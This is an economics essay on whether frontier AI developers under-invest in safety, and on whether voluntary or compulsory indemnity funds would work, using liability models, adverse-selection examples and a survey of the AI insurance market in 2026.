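# Mandatory and Voluntary Safety Standards for Frontier AI Developers: The Economic Arguments

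## Why might frontier AI developers choose too little safety on their own?

Frontier AI developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Many researchers think these models could soon cause, or help someone cause, accidents at least as bad as a nuclear meltdown or a major oil spill. Safety standards for these companies can be voluntary or mandatory. A voluntary commitment is a safety promise that no law specifically requires a developer to make or keep. A mandatory standard applies to every developer within its scope and carries a legal penalty for breach. Indemnity schemes, in which a fund or a government charges its members fees and pays certain third-party claims against them, can also be voluntary or mandatory. There is little reason to compel developers who would take enough care anyway, so the economic argument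 starts with what a profit-seeking developer does when nobody compels it.

A safety regime determines who must join, what members must do, who checks compliance, and what happens after a breach. In a fully voluntary regime, the developer decides whether to promise anything, writes the promise, checks its own conduct, and answers for a breach only to customers, staff and the press. In a fully mandatory regime, legislators write the duty and decide which developers it covers, usually by training compute and revenue. A regulator then checks compliance, and courts impose penalties. Many regimes combine the two. For example, a government can let developers choose whether to join but bind those that do, or it can require every developer to publish a safety plan but let each decide what the plan contains. It therefore helps to ask which of these decisions a regime called "voluntary" leaves to the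 developer.

An externality is a cost of an activity that falls on people other than those who decide on it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes one in AI, where firms that deploy unverified AI agents keep the gains while everyone bears the systemic risk, and nobody charges the firms for it. Economists use "care" to mean spending or delay that lowers the chance or size of an accident. For a frontier developer, that could mean longer testing before release, tighter security, or research into how to control the model.

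A developer has private information when it knows something about its own risk that the insurer or regulator does not. This can lead to adverse selection. If a fund covers all developers at one price, those that know they are safe leave because the price is too high for them, while the riskiest stay. Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else will bear the loss. A voluntary scheme must meet a participation constraint, which means that joining must leave each developer at least as well off as staying out. The designer also wants the scheme to be incentive compatible, so that each member does best by acting or reporting as the designer intends. A fee based on a developer's own unchecked estimate of its risk is not incentive compatible, because the developer can lower its fee by reporting a lower risk.

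### The standard model of care

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, worked out the basic model of a firm that cannot pay for the harm it might do. In Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, the firm chooses a level of care, x. Write c(x) for the yearly cost of that care, p(x) for the yearly probability of an accident, which falls as x rises, and L for the loss that an accident inflicts on other people. The cost to everybody together, firm and victims alike, is

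c(x) + p(x)·L

and the efficient level of care is the one that makes this sum smallest. At that level one more dollar of care prevents exactly one more dollar of expected harm. A firm that had to pay for every accident in full would minimise the same sum, and would need no regulator to tell it how careful to be. Courts, however, cannot collect more than a firm has. With A for the assets that courts can reach, the firm minimises

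c(x) + p(x)·min(L, A)

where min(L, A) is the smaller of the loss and the assets. Once L is larger than A, further harm costs the firm nothing. Such a firm is judgment-proof: unable to pay the full damages it could cause, and so undeterred by the part it cannot pay. Shavell's own illustration is an electric utility with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing losses in the billions.

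In a hypothetical case, an AI developer can spend $0.5 billion a year on extra care, which cuts the yearly probability of a $100 billion accident from 2% to 1%. The care is well worth having because it reduces expected harm by $1 billion a year, twice what it costs. But courts can reach only $20 billion of the developer's assets, so its own expected liability falls by just 1% of that, or $0.2 billion a year. Because this saving is less than the cost of the care, the developer declines, even if it has no malice and judges the odds correctly.

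How rich a developer must be before it chooses the extra care depends on the liability rule. Under strict liability, a firm pays for any accident it causes, so the extra care saves it 1% of its assets, and it takes that care once its assets reach $50 billion. Under negligence, a firm pays only if it took less care than the law requires. If the law requires the extra care, taking it removes the firm's liability, which saves 2% of its assets and lowers the threshold to $25 billion.

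| Assets that courts can reach | Yearly saving from care, strict liability | Yearly saving from care, negligence | Does the developer spend $0.5bn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20bn | $0.2bn | $0.4bn | Under neither rule |
| $30bn | $0.3bn | $0.6bn | Under negligence only |
| $60bn | $0.6bn | $1.2bn | Under both rules |
| $100bn | $1.0bn | $2.0bn | Under both rules |

Shavell proves more generally that, under strict liability, firms with few enough assets take no care, and above that point care rises with assets. Under negligence, care jumps to the efficient level once a firm's assets reach a threshold that is still below the harm it could do. This advantage of negligence depends on courts knowing what efficient care is, which is difficult for a technology whose safety practices change from year to year. Negligence also gives a firm that has taken due care no reason to consider whether the activity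 is worth its risks, because the firm pays nothing for the accidents that still happen.

Under strict liability, judgment-proof firms also make the wrong decision about whether to run a project at all. In the invented example, the cheapest way to run the project costs society $1.5 billion a year, made up of $0.5 billion for care and $1 billion in remaining expected harm. The project should therefore go ahead only if it is worth more than $1.5 billion a year. But the developer skips the care, expects to pay only $0.4 billion, and goes ahead with any project worth more than that. Shavell (2005) restates that people whose assets cover the harm choose the right activities and the right care, while people whose assets fall short take up risky activities too often.

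The developer will not buy insurance unprompted. A fair premium for $100 billion of cover at a 2% risk is $2 billion a year, and four-fifths of that pays for losses the developer would never have borne. A risk-neutral firm, which cares only about expected money, therefore turns the offer down, and a risk-averse firm buys cover only if its assets exceed some critical level. If the developer were insured and the insurer could observe its care, spending the $0.5 billion on safety would cut the premium from $2 billion to $1 billion, so the developer would spend it. If the insurer cannot observe care, moral hazard sets in and the result may be worse than no insurance.

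A firm with few assets could in theory take too much care, because it gets a discount on care: the money it spends is money its victims can no longer collect. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest (2006), in *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?*, argue that this can happen only if care lowers the probability of harm, not just its size. For rare disasters, the discount hardly matters. In the invented case, it is 1% of $0.5 billion, or $5 million.

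### How well the model fits frontier AI

A shortage of assets may not explain much about the companies that build frontier models, since they are not small utilities. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, examined whether each company's finances could survive a sudden liability of $20 billion. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells insurance for AI, though the company did not fund the research.) Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily, as each has net assets and revenues in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Start-ups are less secure. Most of what they own is algorithms, brand and the know-how of their staff, which creditors cannot easily sell, and California does not enforce contracts that would stop those staff from leaving for a competitor. Trout thinks it plausible that many start-ups would go bankrupt. Anthropic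 and OpenAI might survive by raising more money if their investors remained confident, and xAI had the backing of the world's richest man.

These figures are from mid-2025, and the larger start-ups would probably do better now, after another year of rapid growth. A more serious problem is that the $20 billion threshold is not based on how much harm an AI disaster might do, which Trout deliberately avoided estimating. It is roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. A company that passes the test can therefore pay for an insurable disaster, but every company is judgment-proof if the disaster is large enough. If a disaster would do $1 trillion of harm, cutting its yearly probability by one percentage point is worth $10 billion to society as a whole, but only $3 billion to a company with $300 billion to lose.

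Still, Trout concludes, with some surprise, that judgment-proofness is not the main cause of the problem. Trout's gut feeling is that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI would not act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or $80 billion, in cash in case of a major accident. This is weak evidence, since others may feel differently. The better argument is that the basic model counts only a firm's present assets and leaves out future profits, competitors and errors of judgment. Once these are included, a company with ample assets can still take too little care.

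Frontier AI developers are racing for market share. At the valuations of early 2025, investors were paying about 75 times annual revenue for OpenAI and about 800 times for xAI, which makes sense only if they expect a very large market and a big share of it for the winners. In a race, three months of extra testing cost far more than the testers' salaries, because a rival may take customers in the meantime. This raises c(x), the cost of care in the firm's sum, so the firm takes less care. (Game theorists have built formal models of such races.) However, the race also raises spending on research that wins customers, including some safety research. A developer that cured language models of "hallucinating", or stating falsehoods as fact, would sell more of its product, but making a rare catastrophe even less likely brings in no such revenue.

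Trout argues that developers neglect rare catastrophes, citing press reports that leading companies rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them after release, and OpenAI's decision to disband its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling future superhuman systems. Trout also draws on a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have more or much more priority. Fewer respondents chose "much more" when the survey's examples of safety research included everyday problems such as biased decisions, which Trout takes as a sign that the neglect concerns catastrophes in particular. This evidence is suggestive, but a handful of bad episodes does not establish how a company usually behaves, and the survey does not show how much safety research would be efficient.

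Start-ups that lose money have a further reason to hurry. Trout uses a model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which either poor profits or a liability bill can bankrupt a firm. Owners who mostly fear the liability bill take more care than the basic model of a judgment-proof firm predicts, sometimes even more than is efficient, because bankruptcy would cost them their future profits as well as their present assets. Owners who mostly fear running out of money take less care than the basic model predicts. Trout expects AI start-ups to behave like this second group, because they are in danger of falling behind every quarter, while a catastrophic lawsuit is remote.

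Developers may also spend too little on safety research because their competitors benefit from it, an effect economists call spillovers. When one developer finds a new way to test or control a model, others can learn to use it too. Suppose that a $300 million research project would save each of five developers $200 million in expected losses. The project is worth $1 billion to the five together, yet no single developer will pay for it, because each would spend $300 million to save $200 million. The cost also comes up front and does not depend on sales, so each developer recovers less of it when more rivals share the market. Trout does not claim that all safety research has this problem. Companies have put a great deal of work into training models on human feedback, which improves the product they sell. It is less clear that they will fund exploratory work that may need a scientific breakthrough.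 Evidence from other industries is thin. One study found more investment in pollution control where a few firms dominated an industry, but later work contradicted it.

A shared reputation also causes free-riding. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the public and regulators turned against the whole American nuclear industry, not just the plant's owner. When the owner sued the manufacturer and damaging facts about both began to come out, other plant owners pressed them into an abrupt settlement. An AI developer whose carelessness caused a similar accident would bear only part of the lost trust. Its competitors would bear the rest, so the developer leaves that part out when deciding how much safety is worthwhile. Even well-meaning developers may release dangerous models. If ten of them each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous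 model to be safe, the chance that at least one releases such a model is about 40%, a problem philosophers call the unilateralist's curse.

Trout's last major item is overconfidence. Founders of technology companies tend to be optimistic and tolerant of risk, and venture investors reward them for it. Under competition, the developer who builds the most powerful system fastest is quite likely the one who most underestimates the danger. Experience corrects such people when accidents are frequent, but may never do so when accidents are rare. The effect of overconfidence can be larger than that of missing assets. If the developer in the invented case had the full $100 billion needed to pay for the harm, but its managers believed the risk was a tenth of what it really is, they would think that the extra care cuts the probability of an accident from 0.2% to 0.1%. The care would then appear to save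 $0.1 billion at a cost of $0.5 billion, and they would decline it just as the poor firm did.

If officials came to regard the industry as vital to the economy or national security, developers might hope for a government rescue and take even less care. Trout gives this less weight. The companies responsible for the Deepwater Horizon oil spill seem to have received little charity, and a government that wants to punish an industry with new regulation is not very likely to bail it out at the same time.

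### Customers who pay for safety

However, developers have a commercial reason to take care when accidents would harm their own customers. Customers will pay less for a product that might harm them, so the developer loses money even where no court would find it liable. In the invented case, taking care costs the developer $0.3 billion a year more than the developer gains from it. If customers would together pay $0.3 billion a year more for the safer model, that would close the gap without any law. Trout reviews theoretical work on such accidents and finds that market pressure can partly, and sometimes wholly, substitute for liability. It works less well when buyers cannot tell how safe the product is. Individual chatbot users can consult published error rates and reviews. A business that builds an AI system into its operations has a much harder time judging what might go wrong, although insurers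 and AI companies have begun to sell such businesses cover for small and medium-sized losses.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives the most detailed model of this commercial pressure. In the paper, one provider supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The provider first decides how much safety training to do, which benefits every firm. Each firm then bargains with the provider over the fee, decides how much safety training to add for its own use, and competes for sales. Accidents such as bad legal advice or abusive replies cost the firms money through lost reputation or fines. They cost the provider nothing directly, but the provider can charge more for a safer model because it is worth more to the firms.

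As long as the firms do some safety training of their own, the total safety of each one's system (the firm's own training plus the useful part of the provider's) comes out at

(β·b·S/λ)^(1/(1+β))

where b is the accident cost that training can remove, β is how quickly accidents fall as training data grow, λ is the price of a unit of training, and S is how strongly the firm's profit responds to its costs per unit sold. Competition does its work through S. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals. The firm counts those sales as a gain; for the industry as a whole they are merely a transfer.

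So the downstream firms invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, whatever the number of competitors. They may also invest more than would maximise market welfare, which adds consumers' benefit from the goods they buy to that profit, but only if competition is strong enough. With m firms and a substitutability γ between 0 and 1, where 1 means that the products are interchangeable, they overinvest by this second standard only if γ²(m−1) + γ is greater than 2. Two firms never meet this condition. Five firms meet it when γ is above about 0.59, and ten when it is above about 0.42. In less competitive markets, firms invest too little for market welfare.

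The upstream provider, which corresponds to the frontier developer, may invest too little in safety, both for the industry and for market welfare. Its safety work helps all the firms at once, but it recovers only the share of the gain that it can win in bargaining. Suppose that the firms pay by subscription, that the provider gets half of the gain, and that its safety data carry over imperfectly to the firms' tasks (an exponent of one half in the model). As long as the firms also do safety training, the provider then does about a quarter of the training that would be best by either standard. The firms make up the difference, so total safety does not fall, but each pays separately for work that the provider could have done once for all of them. Together the firms would be willing to pay for more upstream work, but none offers to because each bargains with the provider separately. If there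 are enough firms, the provider does all the safety training. Total safety may then be too high or too low, because rivalry among the firms raises it while the provider's partial share of the gain lowers it.

Tsoy argues in an appendix that rival providers would lower fees without changing how much anyone invests in safety. This fits poorly with Trout's account of the race because the rivals in Tsoy's analysis only give customers an alternative, and none can win a lasting lead by being first. Market welfare also leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers. When Tsoy adds this harm, the best level of safety investment may rise or fall, because safer systems are cheaper to run, so firms sell more, and larger sales bring more of the accidents that no training can remove.

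Tsoy's analysis covers minor errors that become rarer with more training data and expressly excludes catastrophes. The customers in it therefore put no pressure on a provider to prevent an accident like the $100 billion one, most of whose victims may never have bought anything from the developer. For minor errors, Tsoy finds that a mandatory minimum for either the provider's AI model or the finished product never lowers total safety, though a very strict one could lead firms to stop using the AI model or drive the provider out of the market. Moving existing liability from the firms to the provider changes neither safety nor profits, because the provider adds the cost to its fees.

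## What happens to an indemnity scheme that developers may decline to join?

A developer that could never pay for the worst accident it might cause has little reason to buy cover for it. Even if developers do want cover, perhaps because large customers insist on it, a fund that pays third-party claims against any developer that joins can fail through adverse selection.

George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) describes this problem in the used-car market. Sellers know whether their own car is good and buyers do not, so good and bad cars sell at the same price, which reflects average quality. Owners of good cars find that price too low and keep them. Average quality falls, buyers offer less, and more owners withdraw. In Akerlof's numerical example, buyers value every car 50% more than its owner does, so every car should sell, yet none sells at any price. Akerlof saw the same process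 in medical insurance for people over 65. As premiums rise, the people who still buy insurance are increasingly sure they will need it.

### Four developers and one fee

Suppose developers A, B, C and D have expected yearly losses of $10m, $20m, $40m and $80m. (D's figure could come from a 1% yearly chance of an $8bn claim.) Each developer knows its own figure, but the fund knows only the average. Each would pay up to 25% more than its expected loss to get rid of the risk. The fund must break even and charges every member the same fee.

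| Round | Members | Break-even fee | Who leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D | $37.5m | A, who would pay at most $12.5m, and B, at most $25m |
| 2 | C, D | $60m | C, who would pay at most $50m |
| 3 | D | $80m | Nobody, since D would pay up to $100m |

By the third round D is the only member left, and its premium equals its expected cost to the fund, so the fund no longer spreads risk among developers. This happens even though nobody lied or made a mistake. If the fund had known each developer's risk and set premiums to match, all four would have joined. Together they would have valued the cover at $37.5m a year more than it cost, compared with $20m when only D is covered.

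The collapse depends on the fund charging every developer the same price, which it usually does because developers' risks are private information. If a law required a single price, the fund would lose the same members even if it knew that D was eight times as dangerous as A.

The developers must also value cover only modestly. If each would pay 60% more than its expected loss, C would put up with the $60m fee and stay. Keeping A as well takes a great deal more:

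| What each would pay above its expected loss | Who stays | Fee |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 50% | D | $80m |
| From 50% to just under 133% | C and D | $60m |
| From about 133% to just under 275% | B, C and D | $46.7m |
| 275% or more | All four | $37.5m |

These thresholds are high because the four developers' expected losses differ so much. If those losses were $34m, $36m, $39m and $41m, the fee would still be $37.5m, and a 25% margin would keep everybody in. A government could also get all four of the original developers to join by charging each $12.5m, the most that A will pay, and having taxpayers cover the remaining $100m a year.

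### Letting developers choose how much cover to buy

In *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets*, Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz (1976) allowed insurers to offer several contracts that differ in both price and amount of cover. An insurer can then infer something about a customer's risk from the contract the customer chooses. A firm that thinks a claim unlikely will accept partial cover for a lower price, while a firm that expects claims will pay more for full cover.

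The same four developers illustrate how such a menu works, assuming that cover for a third of a developer's claims is worth a third as much to it as full cover. Each contract's price equals the claims it is expected to cover for its intended developer. D pays $80m for full cover that it values at $100m, a gain of $20m. C's contract must not attract D. At C's rate, full cover would cost $40m and D would gain $60m, so D would switch if C's contract covered more than a third of claims. B's contract must likewise deter C, and A's must deter B, so each covers a third of the share covered by the one before.

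| Developer | Share of claims covered | Price | Gain over having no cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | All | $80m | $20m |
| C | 1/3 | $13.3m | $3.3m |
| B | 1/9 | $2.2m | $0.6m |
| A | 1/27 | $0.4m | $0.1m |

The low-risk developers bear the whole cost of this sorting. A would pay $10m for full cover, and the insurer would sell it at that price, if A could prove that its risk was low. The menu recovers about $4m of the $17.5m lost under the flat fee. It would also be an odd way to compensate victims, since someone harmed by A, the safest developer, would get 1/27 of the claim from the insurer and would have to pursue A for the rest.

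Rothschild and Stiglitz also showed that competition between insurers may leave no stable set of contracts. Suppose there were nine developers like C and one like D. A flat fee of $44m would break even, and everyone would prefer it to the menu, because each C would gain $6m instead of $3.3m. But a rival insurer could then offer 90% cover for $37m. The Cs would switch and D would stay, leaving the flat-fee insurer with only D, whose cover costs more than $44m to provide. A fund with no competitors does not have this problem, but frontier AI has only a handful of developers, so a single very dangerous member can raise the average cost substantially.

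### When the cautious join and the reckless stay out

So far the four developers have differed only in how risky they are. They may also differ in how much they worry about risk, and this can reverse the result. In *Propitious Selection* (1990), David Hemenway argued that people who dislike risk tend both to buy insurance and to take care, a pattern economists now call advantageous selection. Motorcyclists who wear helmets, for example, are more likely to be insured.

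David de Meza and David Webb (2001), in *Advantageous Selection in Insurance Markets*, model a market in which reckless customers take few precautions and have little desire for insurance, but some buy it because cautious customers keep premiums low. De Meza and Webb conclude that the market may then sell too much insurance, and that a tax that drives out the reckless customers can leave everyone better off. That conclusion does not carry over to frontier AI, because the uninsured in their model bear their own losses, while much of the loss caused by a reckless, uninsured developer may fall on other people.

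Suppose A and B are cautious and would pay $35m and $40m for cover, while C would still pay $50m. D's managers believe their risk is a tenth of what it really is, so D will pay no more than $10m. At the opening fee of $37.5m, only B and C join. Their expected losses average $30m, so the fee falls to $30m and A joins too. The fee then falls to $23.3m, which is still more than D will pay. The fund is solvent and cheap to join, and it could run for years without trouble, but the developer responsible for more than half of the expected harm remains outside it.

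In the first example, the fund fills with bad risks, but D is at least a member: it pays a fee, the fund can inspect it, and its victims have someone to claim from. This outcome threatens the fund's finances and the taxpayers who may have to rescue it. In the second, the fund's accounts look excellent but nobody is monitoring D, which is worse if the scheme is meant to prevent a catastrophe or compensate its victims. Compulsory membership would bring in both A and D, but a voluntary scheme needs a different remedy for each. Better information about risk would let it offer A a fair price, but would not attract a developer that does not believe it is dangerous, or one with so few assets that other people would bear most of its losses anyway.

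### Does a developer know its own risk?

The fund can unravel as Akerlof's market did only if developers have private information about their risk, and it is not obvious that they have much. In October 2026 Anthropic filed an S-1, the registration statement that American regulators require before a company sells shares to the public. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, the company says it cannot guarantee that it will correctly identify the capabilities it ought to restrict. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes a warning that AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". Lawyers write such passages partly to protect the company from its shareholders, so the passages tend to be pessimistic. Still, it is hard to believe that any developer has a good private estimate of its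 yearly chance of causing a disaster.

The fund would benefit if none of the four developers knew which of them was D. Each would then expect to lose the average, $37.5m, and would pay up to $46.9m for cover, so all four would join at the flat fee.

However, a developer can decide that a flat fee is a bad deal if it has some idea of how its risk compares with its competitors', even without knowing its absolute risk. It knows how long it tested a model, which internal warnings it overruled, and which failures never reached the press. Insurers know much less. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an analysis by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which found that insurers cannot properly evaluate frontier models. Developers restrict access to some of the most capable models, such as Anthropic's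 Mythos, and public benchmarks no longer distinguish between the best ones. As safety testing improves, developers may learn more about their own risk. Unless they share the results, those whose results show lower risk will have a reason to leave, so better risk measurement could make a voluntary flat-fee fund less stable.

Cautious developers also have reason to join, because insurance can advertise quality. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, describes how Microsoft promised in late 2023 to cover customers against copyright claims over its Copilot tools, and how companies from OpenAI to Adobe made similar promises within months. Smaller vendors bought insurance to offer something comparable, and their insurers required safeguards in return. (Dattani and Kvist co-founded the insurer that Trout works for, so all three have an interest in this account.)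 Insurance advertises quality only if the insurer turns some applicants away or charges them more, because customers could learn nothing from a developer's membership of a fund that admits everybody at one price.

For catastrophic risk, the more likely failure seems to be that dangerous developers stay out, though no data exist to settle this. Developers probably have little private knowledge about very rare events, which weakens adverse selection. Trout thinks competition selects for overconfidence, which would reduce demand for cover most among the developers who need it most. For frequent, smaller claims, such as those over copyright or bad advice, developers have better records, so ordinary adverse selection is more plausible.

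### What cover AI developers have in 2026

Frontier developers already buy the same insurance as other large technology companies. Trout lists three policies that matter most. Technology errors-and-omissions cover may pay when a negligently built product gives wrong information or makes a bad transaction. Commercial general liability may pay for bodily injury and physical property damage. Some cyber policies may pay if an AI agent creates a security hole or makes a data breach worse. Few of these contracts mention AI, so insurers call the cover "silent", and courts tend to read an ambiguous contract in the policyholder's favour. When Trout wrote in 2025, brokers generally expected existing policies to cover most of the AI losses seen by then.

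Trout considers it almost certain that existing policies exclude several kinds of catastrophe: war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. The policies also limit what the insurer pays for any single error, no matter how many people sue over it.

The amounts insured are small for companies of this size. CSIS repeats a *Financial Times* report from October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300m for emerging AI risks, which is 0.3% of the $100bn accident in the earlier example. A single copyright settlement has already cost Anthropic $1.5bn, five times OpenAI's cover. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Book Settlement Leaves A Wider Copyright Fight Ahead* reports that the company paid $300m of the settlement in 2025 and still carried $1.2bn as a liability at the end of June 2026. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could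 be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that insurance did not cover the full settlement.

The developers therefore mostly insure themselves. Anthropic can afford to. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing by the blogger thezvi, puts the company's money on hand at $131bn. A company that rich has little need for a $300m policy except to satisfy customers, which suggests that it may value modest cover at barely more than its expected claims. OpenAI and Anthropic have also reportedly explored captives, subsidiaries that a company funds to insure itself. As CSIS points out, a captive mostly moves money within one balance sheet. The owner still bears the whole loss unless the captive buys reinsurance.

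Developers also pass risk to their customers by contract. CSIS quotes OpenAI's standard business terms, which cap its liability to a customer at the fees paid over the previous twelve months. Copyright is the usual exception, since the main providers indemnify their customers against copyright claims. These caps bind only those who sign them, so third parties harmed by a model can still sue for the full amount.

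Meanwhile, insurers are excluding AI from ordinary business policies. The Insurance Services Office, which publishes standard policy wording in the United States, introduced an exclusion for generative AI in general liability policies on 1 January 2026. One insurer, W.R. Berkley, proposed to refuse any claim that involves "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a plaintiff could void a company's cover just by alleging that AI was involved. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a review that found 2,369 generative AI exclusions filed for general liability policies across 49 states by mid-2026. CSIS reports that state regulators approved more than 80% of such requests. These counts overstate how much cover companies have already lost, because filing an exclusion only gives an insurer the option to use it. AIG, for example, said it had no current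 plans to use such exclusions.

The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, matched 14 kinds of AI risk against eight lines of corporate insurance. In the version that CSIS reproduces, cover was available for 13 of the 112 combinations, limited for nine and excluded for the other 90. The remaining cover includes injury and property damage caused by faulty AI products, privacy breaches, and discrimination by hiring software. Many of the gaps would exist without AI, since no one expects a cyber policy, for example, to cover physical injury.

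A few specialists sell cover written for AI. Armilla offers up to $25m per customer, and both Munich Re and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company offer up to $50m. From January 2027 Cowbell will insure small and medium-sized American businesses against agents that exceed their authority or act without approval, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*. Bloomberg Law notes that some policies cover only a named model used for its declared purpose, and that others exclude "black-box" systems whose behaviour the customer cannot explain. It is unclear how much cover a frontier developer would have under a policy with that second exclusion.

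### Adverse selection, or risks too uncertain to price?

CSIS sees the retreat as an example of the problem Akerlof, Rothschild and Stiglitz described, in which insurers cannot verify what their customers know, so cover shrinks or disappears. A 2025 Lloyd's Market Association survey of 144 market participants suggests that insurers are poorly informed. They often could not tell whether a customer used AI, and they collected little data about its use when writing policies.

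An insurer can be poorly informed about a risk even when its customers know no more than it does. CSIS applies nine tests of whether a risk is insurable, and AI fails three outright. Only one of those failures is unequal information, and another is the size of the largest possible loss. (CSIS gives the third as the frequency of losses in one passage and their average size in another.) Losses so far range from the 812 Canadian dollars Air Canada paid over a chatbot's mistake to Anthropic's $1.5bn. An insurer relying on that record could not set a sensible premium even if its customers told it everything they knew.

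Losses may also arrive together. If thousands of businesses rely on one model, a single defect could produce thousands of claims at once, and premiums from unaffected customers would no longer cover them. Even an insurer that knew the exact chance of a $100 billion accident would refuse to take it on alone. Trout puts the surplus capital of all American property and casualty insurers at about $1.1 trillion, which has to back every house, car and factory they cover. Anthropic acknowledges in its filing, in a passage quoted by National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*, that even "the insurance industry in the aggregate" may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophe.

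The pattern of demand does not look like unravelling either. In the four-developer example, cover stays on sale and the safer firms refuse it because it costs too much. The head of the AI insurer Testudo says in Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* that in 2026 the biggest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover and can afford it, but "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". He sells cover, so he may exaggerate the demand for it. Still, he describes a shortage of supply, and nobody in these accounts describes a careful developer refusing cover because of its price.

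The specialists' limits also suggest that hidden information is not the main obstacle to cover. If it were, a developer could get much more cover by opening its systems to an insurer. Munich Re evaluates at least some of the systems it insures, and Hindustan Times reports that insurers often test AI models in simulation before they write a policy. Even so, the limits stop at about $50m, and no one has yet obtained billions in cover by allowing inspection. The limits may rise as the tests improve.

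The usual statistical test for adverse selection is whether, among customers offered the same terms, those who buy more cover also make more claims. Nobody can run that test on a handful of frontier developers with no catastrophic claims. Hidden information may well matter more for the thousands of ordinary businesses that use AI, whose practices vary widely and whose insurers rarely ask about them. The lack of cover for frontier developers is better explained by losses that are too large, too closely linked and too uncertain to price.

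This is only mildly reassuring for anyone designing a voluntary fund. If a government provided the capacity that insurers lack and offered each developer billions of dollars of cover at a flat fee, developers would for the first time have to decide whether that much cover was worth the price. Each would decide based on what it knew, or wrongly believed, about its own safety.

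## Does making everyone join solve the problem?

If a law required A, B, C and D to join, the fund could not unravel. The fee would stay at $37.5m and all four would have cover. Each developer values cover at 25% more than its expected loss, so covering all four creates $37.5m of value a year on top of the claims paid. The voluntary fund ended up with only D and created $20m. Making everyone join therefore adds $17.5m a year overall, but not every developer is better off.

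| Developer | Expected loss | What cover is worth to it | Gain under the voluntary fund | Gain under compulsion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10m | $12.5m | 0 | −$25m |
| B | $20m | $25m | 0 | −$12.5m |
| C | $40m | $50m | 0 | $12.5m |
| D | $80m | $100m | $20m | $62.5m |
| All four | $150m | $187.5m | $20m | $37.5m |

A and B together pay $45m a year more than their expected losses, while C pays $2.5m less and D $42.5m less. Economists count the change as an improvement because the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, but the scheme doesn't require them to. This is an odd result for a safety policy, because the two safest developers subsidize the most dangerous one, which pays less than half of its expected losses.

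### When a mandate raises welfare

Einav and Finkelstein (2011) work out the general case in *Selection in Insurance Markets*. Insurers that cannot tell customers apart have to charge the average cost of those they insure, but anyone who values cover at more than their own expected claims is worth insuring. If everybody dislikes risk, everybody is worth insuring, and a mandate produces the best outcome. How much it adds depends on the market. Where risks are similar, as when the four developers' losses ran from $34m to $41m, a mandate adds nothing because everyone joins anyway.

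This result assumes that insurance costs nothing to run. Suppose that inspecting a developer and handling its claims costs the fund $4m a year per member. Cover is worth only $2.5m more to A than A's expected loss, so society does better if A goes without. A mandate now gains $1m by insuring B and $6m by insuring C, but loses $1.5m by insuring A. The net gain is $5.5m, but if running costs exceed about $5.8m per member, the mandate does more harm than good. Einav and Finkelstein conclude that we cannot tell from theory whether a real mandate raises welfare, so somebody has to measure the costs and the demand.

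The result can also fail when customers differ in their attitude to risk. In the earlier example of cautious developers and a reckless one, A, B and C insured themselves for $23.3m each, while D, whose managers badly underestimated their risk, stayed out. Forcing all four to buy cover at a flat fee would raise the price to $37.5m each. A, B and C would together pay $42.5m more to cover D, which thinks its cover is worth $10m. Trout warns that a mandate may then just move money from people who worry to people who don't, though it is unclear whether firms behave this way. Any case for forcing D to join has to rest on D's mistake about its own risk or on the people D might harm.

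### Fees that match each developer's risk

Now suppose the fund can measure each developer's risk and charge accordingly, with fees of $10m for A, $20m for B, $40m for C and $80m for D. Each developer values cover at more than its fee, so all four join voluntarily. The total gain is again $37.5m, and no developer subsidises another. Adverse selection therefore justifies compulsory membership only while the fund cannot price risk well.

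The fees would have to be quite accurate. Each developer will tolerate a fee up to 25% above its true expected loss, so it will leave if the fund overestimates that loss by 30%. If the fund underestimates it by 30%, the developer stays and the fund loses money. Errors of that size are almost certain for rare disasters. Partial knowledge can even make things worse, as an example from Einav and Finkelstein shows. Of ten customers, one costs $20 to insure and would pay $30, six cost $5 and would pay $20, and three cost $4 and would pay $7.50. At a single price of $6.20, everyone buys. If the insurer learns to recognise the six who cost $5 and charges them that amount, it has to charge the other four $8 each, and the three who would pay only $7.50 leave.

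Perfect pricing also fails to make D join if D cannot pay for the harm it might do. D's expected loss of $80m came from a 1% yearly chance of an $8bn claim. If D has only $4bn in assets, it can pay only half of that claim, so its own expected loss is $40m. Cover is then worth $50m to D, but a correctly priced policy costs $80m, so D stays out while A, B and C join. A better estimate of D's risk would not change this, because the price is already correct.

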